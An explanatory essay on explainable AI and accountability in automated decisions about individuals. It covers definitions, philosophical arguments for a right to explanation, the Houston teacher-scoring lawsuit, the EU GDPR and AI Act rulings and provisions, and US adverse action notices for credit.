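# Explainable AI and accountability: when explanation requirements help and when they obstruct decisions

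## What explanation, documentation and audits are meant to do

Explainable AI is research into methods for understanding why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. It became a legal and regulatory concern when banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies began using such models in decisions about individuals. Many of the models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs, but the calculation between them involves too many interacting numbers for anyone to follow. Legislators and regulators have responded by asking organisations to explain their systems' decisions, document the systems and open them to audit. Public debate often groups these duties together as transparency, but they serve different people, and an organisation can fulfil one while neglecting the others.

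### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses such a model to decide who gets a loan. A woman who earns £30,000 a year applies. The model calculates a score from her income, debts and payment history, and the bank rejects her application because the score is below its cut-off.

An explanation is an account, addressed to a particular person, of why a system produced a particular output or decision. A good one would let a rejected applicant spot a wrong figure in their file, decide whether to complain, or work out what to change before applying again.

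The bank's validator, who checks models that colleagues have built, wants documentation of each model's purpose, data, design, tests and limits. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, says this file should include the type of model and the reason for choosing it, the source of the training data and why they suit the task, the system's accuracy for different groups, its possible biases and the steps taken against them, and its limitations. With that file, the validator can start the work described in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026: judging whether the model's design and assumptions are sound, comparing its outputs with what happened afterwards, such as whether the people it approved repaid, and checking whether its performance declines as customers and markets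 change. The regulators also look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing inside the bank to get a model changed. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, learns little from a single refusal. It wants to know whether the model turns down creditworthy people in one group more often than in another, and whether the bank understands the risks it is taking. This requires an audit, an examination of the system against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built it. Some auditors are more independent than others. The validator narrowly meets the definition but is paid by the bank. Internal auditors are more independent, and under the American guidance they usually judge whether the bank's checks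 are rigorous without repeating them. An outside firm is more independent still, and the supervisor's own examiners do not work for the bank at all.

The bank could give any one of these people what they need without helping the others. A clear and truthful letter to the applicant doesn't show whether the model treats people of her age or sex worse than others, because that pattern appears only across many decisions. She may never see the validator's file. A model can also pass its audit with a low error rate even if it was wrong about her case.

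### What accountability requires

People make all three requests in the name of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower definition that scholars of government still use. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office, ombudsman or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

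In an accountability relationship, the actor first gives its account, then the forum questions the actor and passes judgment. Bovens insists that the actor must be able to face consequences, because otherwise it is only supplying information. The consequences need not be fines. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without having the power to punish anyone.

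Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the scheme fits the bank reasonably well. The bank's letter to the applicant belongs to the first stage. If she cannot question the letter, or if nobody with authority will look at her complaint, the bank has informed her but is not accountable to her. She is a weak forum on her own because she can ask questions, but needs a court, an ombudsman or a regulator behind her for a bad answer to have consequences for the bank.

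The letter may fall short even as an opening stage. Bovens wants the actor to justify its *conduct*, and a statement that low income pulled her score down describes the model's arithmetic. The bank's conduct includes choosing this model over another, training it on these past customers and setting the cut-off where it did. The bank can explain a single score accurately without mentioning any of those choices. Documentation comes closer because it records the design decisions, which a forum can then ask about. An audit is a form of questioning and may end in a judgement, but Bovens points out that audit offices usually cannot enforce their own findings and depend on some other body to apply pressure. So a bank could explain, document and submit to audits and still not be accountable, if nobody acts on the results.

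By the same reasoning, accountability is distinct from transparency, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that "accountability presupposes transparency". Bovens could accept this, because transparency can be necessary for accountability without being sufficient.

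### Two words with crossed meanings

The usual term in rules on AI is "explainability", while computer scientists more often use "interpretability". Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at that recommendation.

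The attraction of an interpretable model is that it is simple enough for a person to follow how it turns inputs into outputs, and to question anything odd. The EDPS gives the example of a formula for house prices, in which the price is 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a score for the postcode. A flat of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postcode score of 2 therefore comes to 194,000. The reader can also see that ten extra square metres add only 500 while one extra room adds 10,000, and can ask the developers about this before anyone buys a house. A short decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is also interpretable. Nobody can directly read a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, so its users must rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the fact.

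The distinction between explainability and interpretability is useful, but official bodies do not agree on it. NIST says explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why", the reverse of the definitions Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They also hold that interpretable models are explainable but explainable models need not be interpretable. In the same passage they cite a survey by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations* (2018), which asserts the opposite, that explainable models are interpretable by default. Gilpin and colleagues use "explainable" more broadly, to mean that a system can also answer relevant questions and stand up to an audit. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms,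 which is nearly what the Financial Stability Institute calls explainability. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and puts both concepts under explainability.

The differences between definitions of explainability matter in practice because they extend to *who* has to understand the system. Among the definitions that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect, the OECD's concerns the people affected by an outcome, who should get easily understood information about how the system reached it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, asked in 2021 whether "bank personnel" could reasonably understand the system. A bank could fully meet the OCC's test without ever writing to the applicant. The OCC's April bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) has since rescinded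 the handbook booklet that contained the test. The EDPS uses both meanings, treating explainability first as the organisation's understanding of its own system, as distinct from what it owes the public, and then as communication with end users. Saying that a law "requires explainability" is therefore incomplete without specifying who must understand the system.

### Explaining one decision and explaining a model

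A second distinction, between local and global explanations, matches the audiences more closely. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, and global if it describes patterns across a model's behaviour. They suggest that people need local explanations to justify a decision and global ones to detect bias. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise assign local explanations to customers, and global ones to developers, validators and regulators.

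You can't infer the reasons for a single decision from a description of the model as a whole, or the reverse. Postcode might matter very little across a hundred thousand applications and still have changed the outcome of one. The letter sent to an applicant might correctly give her debts as the reason for the decision, even though the model as a whole relies on a factor the supervisor would never allow.

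The main tools for explaining a model's decisions are feature attribution and counterfactual explanation. Feature attribution, of which SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods, is applied after the model has produced an output and assigns each input a share of it, such as "income 40%, debts 30%, payment history 20%". How these methods calculate the shares, and whether the shares describe what the model did, are large, separate questions. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000.

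A model card is a standard document stating a model's intended use, data, performance and known limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages that includes uses the developers advise against and test results for separate groups and combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges answered that the company hired both women and Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men who worked in its factories. A lender that reported refusals by sex and then by race could hide the same kind of gap. Mitchell and colleagues hope that people affected by a model will also read its card and use it to seek remedies, but a refused loan applicant can learn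 from it only how the model performs on people like her, not why she was refused.

Every explanation tool involves a trade-off between being easy to understand and being complete. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation complete when it describes the system accurately enough to predict what it will do in other situations. Listing every parameter and operation of a neural network would explain it completely, but for one well-known image classifier that means about fifty million parameters, and ten billion operations per picture. A letter that an applicant can read has to omit almost all of this, and the organisation with the most to gain from a reassuring letter usually chooses what to include. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to win people's trust if they cannot understand its limitations.

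### What the dispute is about

Almost everyone agrees that the bank should be accountable, but they disagree about whether more explanation makes it more accountable. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024), a legal study of the EU's AI Act, argues without reservation that it does. It calls explainability "a prerequisite for accountability, fairness, public trust, and effective regulation and supervision", because authorities cannot check compliance in a system whose reasoning they cannot see. The opposing view is that explanation duties take up staff time, produce text that no one holding the bank to account ever uses, and exclude models that predict better but that nobody can explain. Excluding such a model hurts the applicant the rule was meant to protect if the model would have correctly rated them a good risk.

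Some people hold that the bank owes the applicant an explanation as a matter of respect, whether or not it improves any decision, because the refusal alters her life and she should be able to understand and contest it. Others see little value in explanations and would rely on outcome testing, which judges a system by measured results such as error rates and differences between groups. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree with this second group. They point out that nobody demands an explanation from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because engineers have studied and validated the problem well enough to trust the system. Lending is harder, on their account, because "fair" may be too abstract to write fully into a model or a test.

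Another camp would have the bank use a model simple enough to read instead of an opaque one, with or without a computed explanation. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) takes this view and criticizes reviews of the field for failing to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a model that needs no such explanation. Whether the simple model is a good choice depends largely on how much accuracy, if any, it gives up.

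People who favor documentation and audits doubt that the applicant is the right reader. She sees one decision and has neither the data nor the training to find a fault in the model, whereas a validator or outside auditor may have both. This position depends heavily on the later stages in Bovens's scheme, because documentation doesn't hold anyone to account unless someone with power reads it.

Finally, some want the duties to vary with risk, so that a model that sorts a bank's post is exempt from most of the requirements for one that refuses loans. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue for this, but point out that when bank regulators do it now, a model's opacity helps to put it in the high-risk class, so the heaviest demands for explanation fall on the models least able to meet them. Their proposed remedy is an explainability waiver, which would let a bank use a model that falls short of an explainability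 standard in return for better performance and other safeguards. They would grant it only where the shortfall is limited and the performance gain is clear and significant. They would also expect the bank to test the model's stability often, keep people overseeing it, and be ready to switch it off quickly where a failure could do serious harm.

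## The case that people are owed an explanation

If the woman whose loan application the bank refused has a right to an explanation, the bank may not be free to trade that right for other benefits under an explainability waiver. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the most influential argument that she has this right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022).

### The argument from self-advocacy

Following T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so anyone proposing one must show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the cost. Her premises follow that order:

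1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to those with power over them and to pursue their goals within the rules.
2. Opaque institutions, including those that rely on opaque algorithms, threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision-makers can provide those explanations at a tolerable cost.

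Self-advocacy covers having a say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes or unfairness put right. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. Vredenburgh limits her argument to hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, which she takes to include private firms that control important goods.

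The argument depends most on its third premise. A sceptic can agree that people need to defend themselves against opaque institutions and still think that evidence of wrongdoing, such as an audit might find, would let them do so with less effort than an explanation. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. No employer told him why, but a friend let him know that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh suggests that if his father had not been a lawyer, Behm would have had the same evidence but probably would not have known that he could use it. He would have needed to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to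 the job before he could see that it might not be.

This supports the premise only in part. Most people in Behm's position lack a lawyer, and a free one might have been able to make their case with the evidence alone. Vredenburgh also wants people to have free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers who help welfare claimants. But even a lawyer has to know what rule the employer applied to argue that it was a bad one, and the rule is most of what Vredenburgh asks for.

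She asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need in order to object to the rule or to how someone applied it. A causal explanation states what generally causes the outcome the rule rewards, such as the habits that make borrowers likely to repay. Neither describes how a model arrived at one applicant's score. Her example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly and so sent false debt notices to seasonal workers. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

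Vredenburgh also relies on this generality to defend the fourth premise. Explanations tailored to each person would cost too much, and simple ones might be useless on their own, so she proposes simple explanations with free experts to help people use them. For complex models, she relies on approximating them with simpler ones, which she says is possible and cheap. This part of her defence fails if the simpler model is inaccurate. She accepts that some models may be impossible to summarise accurately, and says the right can then rule out using the opaque model at all for decisions that impose serious harm or withhold something people are entitled to.

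Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) think requiring explanations has greater drawbacks than she allows. They argue that insisting on explanations that are both true and checkable makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require one in particular cases.

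### Why an accurate model can still make decisions worse

Vredenburgh's argument will not persuade someone who thinks good results are enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, tries to convince that person on their own terms. He compares their position to the familiar view that a criminal trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. If that view is right, the accuracy that matters is that of the whole procedure, which in high-stakes settings usually includes a person who makes the final decision and must judge when to overrule the model.

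People sometimes rely on AI advice too little and sometimes too much. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) gave participants advice that was right 86% of the time about which hotel reviews were fake, but they did no better than people without it because they mostly stuck to their own answers. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one.

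Those results show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that in most experiments, showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals changes little. He replies that the participants could not predict the model's behaviour any better afterwards, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would do. That is fair, but it makes his own claim hard to test, because he could say of any explanation that fails to help that it didn't explain anything. His positive evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the answer easier to check, and one by Spatola (2024), in which people solving puzzles relied on a chatbot less if it explained its answers. Those who saw only answers kept relying on it just as much after it started making more mistakes.

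Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant who thinks the bank has the wrong facts needs to see its data. If she accepts the facts but disputes the bank's conclusion, she needs to know its reasoning, which an accuracy figure doesn't provide. The organisation also needs to know why an error happened to prevent the next one. Sometimes the cause is easy to guess from the pattern of errors, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outputs alone, and a procedure that can't be improved in response to them may do worse over the years than its accuracy at launch suggests. But Buijsman admits that even developers who know the cause often have few remedies besides retraining the model.

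However, he concludes only that the decision has to be explainable. An opaque system can contribute to it as long as the system's output isn't more or less the decision itself. He thinks nobody can yet properly explain the most advanced systems, so a strict requirement would keep them out of every high-stakes use. And if an opaque system improves results even after accounting for people under-using it, over-trusting it and struggling to correct it, he sees no remaining objection based on outcomes.

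He gives several examples. Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and which tests to run next. The doctor then decides from the test results and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the system. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) describe a health insurer that automatically pays claims a model scores highly and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without the model's help. Every rejected claimant can get reasons from the person who rejected the claim. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read the same scans independently, and either could send a woman for further tests.

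The insurer's design would suit the bank. A model could approve the safest applicants, and a loan officer who had not seen the scores could decide the others. The bank would have to pay for the officers and might lose some of the model's accuracy on the applicants who are hardest to judge. The design also fails when places are limited. An insurer can pay one claim without refusing another, but an employer that lets a model fill five vacancies has in effect rejected everyone else, and nobody can tell them why.

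Some opacity also remains in the medical examples. When the AI system alone flags a scan, the woman goes for further tests because of an output that no one can explain. The sepsis system influences which tests doctors run, so a possibility it never flags may be missing from an otherwise excellent explanation. Buijsman partly addresses this by assuming that doctors stay good at choosing tests themselves.

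### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district stopped using an algorithm to dismiss teachers partly because there was no way to check its results. From 2011 the Houston Independent School District, a public employer, rated many of its teachers by "value-added" scores, which compare the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left each year over the next few years. The teachers' union and a group of teachers sued in 2014.

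In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described a teacher-scoring system that almost nobody could check. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the school district, which did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to. The teachers' expert witness saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The school district also told teachers that it could not correct one person's score alone. It would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

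The Fourteenth Amendment bars a public body from taking away someone's property without due process of law, and most of the teachers had contracts that gave them a property interest in their jobs. Earlier cases in the same circuit required the employer to state the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for the employee to show any error. In a 1982 case, two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a urine test when the samples were no longer available. The appeals court decided that describing the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for letting them test the samples themselves. The judge in Houston, Stephen Smith, thought the teachers were in the same position. They had received an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of their students, but they could not check whether their own scores were right.

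The judge therefore allowed the due process claim to go forward, but he did not issue a final judgment for the teachers. He considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method from the right data. The district won on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". The district also defeated the claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection. The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

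The two sides settled that October. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss a teacher over a value-added score the teacher could not independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, but the lawsuit made it harder to bring back a value-added system. The district had told the court that it was still considering value-added models, and the union said that no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

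The case supports a right to check a decision more directly than a right to an explanation, though it is often useful to supporters of explanation duties. The teachers already had some explanation, and a better one would not have revealed a data-entry mistake. The main obstacle was also commercial secrecy, so the district could have looked for a supplier willing to let others inspect its method. By contrast, a bank could publish every line of a neural network's code and still be unable to say why it turned someone down.

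### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Judge Smith found the policy rational enough to be lawful, but would not accept that individual teachers had a fair chance to contest their scores. A decision-maker can have good reasons for a policy without being able to show that it reached the right result in a particular case. This difference matters for *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), which proposes replacing the right to an explanation with a right to a justification.

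They distinguish two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. They imagine a man who gives blood because he wants a convenient test for a disease he fears he has. His motive explains the act but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. On their view, computed explanations of black-box models are meant to provide something like a motivating reason and usually fail to. A patient placed low on the waiting list for a kidney should instead be told why his place is fair, given how badly he and others need a transplant and how likely it is to succeed.

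Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeals court, which examines the reasons a trial judge gave and does not try to find out what the judge was actually thinking. They also point out that a transparent rule can be indefensible, as an organ-allocation formula would be if it marked patients down for driving a red sports car.

Vredenburgh's normative explanation, which gives the rule and the reasons for it, comes close to what they call a justification. The two sides disagree less than their terms suggest, and both could accept Buijsman's view that the decision is what needs explaining. But the comparison with an appeals court overlooks that appeals judges can usually take the facts as settled because a trial has already tested them, while nobody had tested the Houston scores. "Your students fell behind" might be a good reason to dismiss a teacher, but it would sound just as good if SAS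 had used the wrong students' results.

### What different complaints require

How much a person needs to know about a model depends on what they think went wrong. Huang and Grote (2026) sort complaints in roughly this way in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, and their categories fit the woman whose loan application the bank refused.

If she suspects that the bank has her debts wrong, she needs to see her file. Huang and Grote note that a counterfactual explanation would expose such an error only if it happened to mention a threshold she knew she had already met. If she thinks the figures are right but the calculation went wrong, she needs someone to repeat it. That may require access to the software, as it did in Houston, though an independent checker could have that access without passing it on to her. If she thinks the rule itself is unfair, she needs the rule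 and the reasons behind it.

Discrimination is harder to show. To find out whether the bank would have approved her had she been a man, someone has to run the model again with that one detail changed. This requires access to the model but no understanding of its inner workings. One run may not be enough, because the bias may appear only in a combination of characteristics, as in the General Motors case. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, and a bank that chooses which results to disclose can pick harmless ones. Huang and Grote would let her run a limited number of her own queries on the model, with a caseworker's help. They admit that this costs money and that too many queries could leak private data.

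Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right to test decisions with altered inputs, and supports it with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. This difference is weak evidence of what access would do for everyone else. Stewart coded all the cases alone and acknowledges that the difference almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do.

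A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the rule makes sense for most people, but this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Unless he learns that his diet drove the prediction, he has no reason to mention the disorder. His file is correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a general account of the rule. He needs an explanation of his own prediction, but a truthful counterfactual would be enough, and the hospital could produce one without examining the model's internal workings.

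Developers have the most use for a model's inner workings, because they have to find out why it fails and fix it. The people affected by its decisions have more use for a way to appeal because, as Vredenburgh accepts, an explanation of why the state denied them a benefit cannot overturn the denial if they have no way to appeal it.

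## How the right to an explanation works in European and American law

European law treats an explanation mainly as a way to help people contest a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its non-binding preamble.

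American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. This requirement covers only credit decisions, whether made by a person or a machine.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union ended the European dispute with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. The court ruled against it in October 2019, deciding that nobody could understand CK's score from what the agency had told her, which was that certain socio-demographic facts about her had counted equally.

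The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new since she won. She sued again, and this time the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. So that she could check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal evidently did not.

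There was also a preliminary difficulty because the phone company, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused CK. The Court of Justice had addressed this problem in December 2023 in a German case about the credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. If that were right, an applicant could be left without an explanation, since the agency would not owe her one and the bank would not know how the agency had arrived at her score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) summarises the test. In that case, the agency is accountable for the score even though another company issues the refusal.

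### Why the algorithm is neither required nor enough

In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it reached about them. Its main reason was that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the grounds for it. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a form she can understand, even if the calculation is complicated.

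The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. Neither a general account of how credit scoring works nor an explanation of the favorable score she had received would meet the test. If the refusal was based on a different assessment, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached that assessment and why it differs from the favorable score.

The Court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It repeated earlier official guidance that companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote pointed out that a counterfactual is a poor way to find errors in someone's file, but the Court left that to another part of Article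 15, which lets people obtain the data itself, including data the company has generated, such as CK's credit profile.

The expert listed what someone would need to verify the score, but most people could do little with that information. The Court instead described what CK would need to understand the score, though she could not tell from that alone whether the agency was telling the truth.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

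Austrian law denied people access to their data, as a rule, if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must instead give that information to the data protection authority, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy, or to a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides whether the person should see all of the information or only part.

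The judge in Houston did not make SAS disclose its trade secrets, whereas the European solution lets an official examine the secret without making it public. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the European case, welcomes this solution as a first step but notes that consumers still have no right to get the protected information directly.

Companies may also be able to avoid this weighing. Arthur Cox advises them to prepare a simple explanation so that they don't have to disclose technical details. If that explanation contains no secrets, the company need not submit anything for weighing, and perhaps nobody will compare the explanation with the formula. A data protection authority can still demand whatever information it needs for its work, but it has to choose to do so.

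National courts and regulators have since applied these rulings unevenly. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* describes a German court's order in Wiesbaden that SCHUFA explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found that another agency, KSV1870, had unlawfully used fully automated scoring to deny someone an energy contract. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the general economic statistics an agency uses in its scores are not the applicant's personal data, so the applicant cannot obtain them through the ordinary right of access. The court did not decide whether the agency must disclose them when it explains its scoring logic.

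### What Article 86 adds when a person makes the decision

The GDPR right is weakest where a person has properly considered the case. If a loan officer reads the score, weighs it against the rest of the file and sometimes overrules it, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated and did not draw strongly on the score.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations whether it built the system or bought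 it.

The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from safety components of critical infrastructure. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, goes through the list, which includes hiring and dismissal, credit scoring, public benefits, health and life insurance, exam marking and emergency triage. Systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, fall under a different annex, so Article 86 does not cover them.

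The Act's preamble refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the article requires less influence. They read it as covering any use that is by its nature capable of significantly influencing the result. They reason that legislators must have meant to add something to Article 22, and that after the SCHUFA judgment a narrow reading would add very little. This is sensible, but the European Parliament proposed the article six months before that judgment, when even a narrow version would have added a good deal.

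Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 86 covers systems that fall within a listed use but that the Act exempts because they do not materially influence decisions. Most commentators think it does not. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree when the system is exempt as its provider supplies it, but they do not think a bank can avoid Article 86 by saying that it used a high-risk system only in a minor way.

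Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Fully automated refusals therefore still fall mostly under the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 of that regulation.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

A week before the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems. It is hard to tell whether the postponement also covers Article 86.

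On a plain reading, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not delay the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The regulation amended Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, so that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended article gives it no later date, so the Act's general starting date still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not change that general date.

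Two other provisions make this less useful than it sounds. Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule for classifying them, in Article 6, has been postponed. Article 86 arguably works without that rule, because it refers directly to the public list in Annex III. Article 111 is a more serious problem. As amended, it exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date of December 2027, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this exempts every bank now using a credit-scoring system, because those systems are already on the market. For systems intended for public authorities, compliance could wait until August 2030.

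Law firms describe the delay in different ways. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) warns against assuming a blanket postponement and tells companies to check the date for each obligation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) likewise ties the new dates to Chapter III, but says that existing types of system can stay on sale without additional obligations if their design does not change. The German firm SZA says more broadly that companies offering or operating high-risk systems have gained time. SRD and Cuatrecasas do not discuss Article 86. It has probably been in force since 2 August 2026, but a bank would likely have a strong argument that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under it.

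### American adverse action notices

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit can get the reasons without having to show how automated the decision was. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B require the lender to notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

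The commentary also describes methods for choosing the reasons, designed for scorecards that award points for each factor. Suppose a scorecard gives the woman from the earlier example 40 points for income, 50 for debts and 60 for payment history, while applicants who barely passed average 75, 65 and 62. She falls short of their average by 35 points on income, 15 on debts and 2 on payment history, so the lender would give income and debts as its principal reasons.

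A complex model does not assign each factor a fixed number of points that lenders can compare. The effect of an applicant's income may depend on her debts, and the effect of both may depend on many other factors, so lenders use feature attribution to estimate which factors mattered most. The law still requires lenders to state the actual reasons for their decisions.

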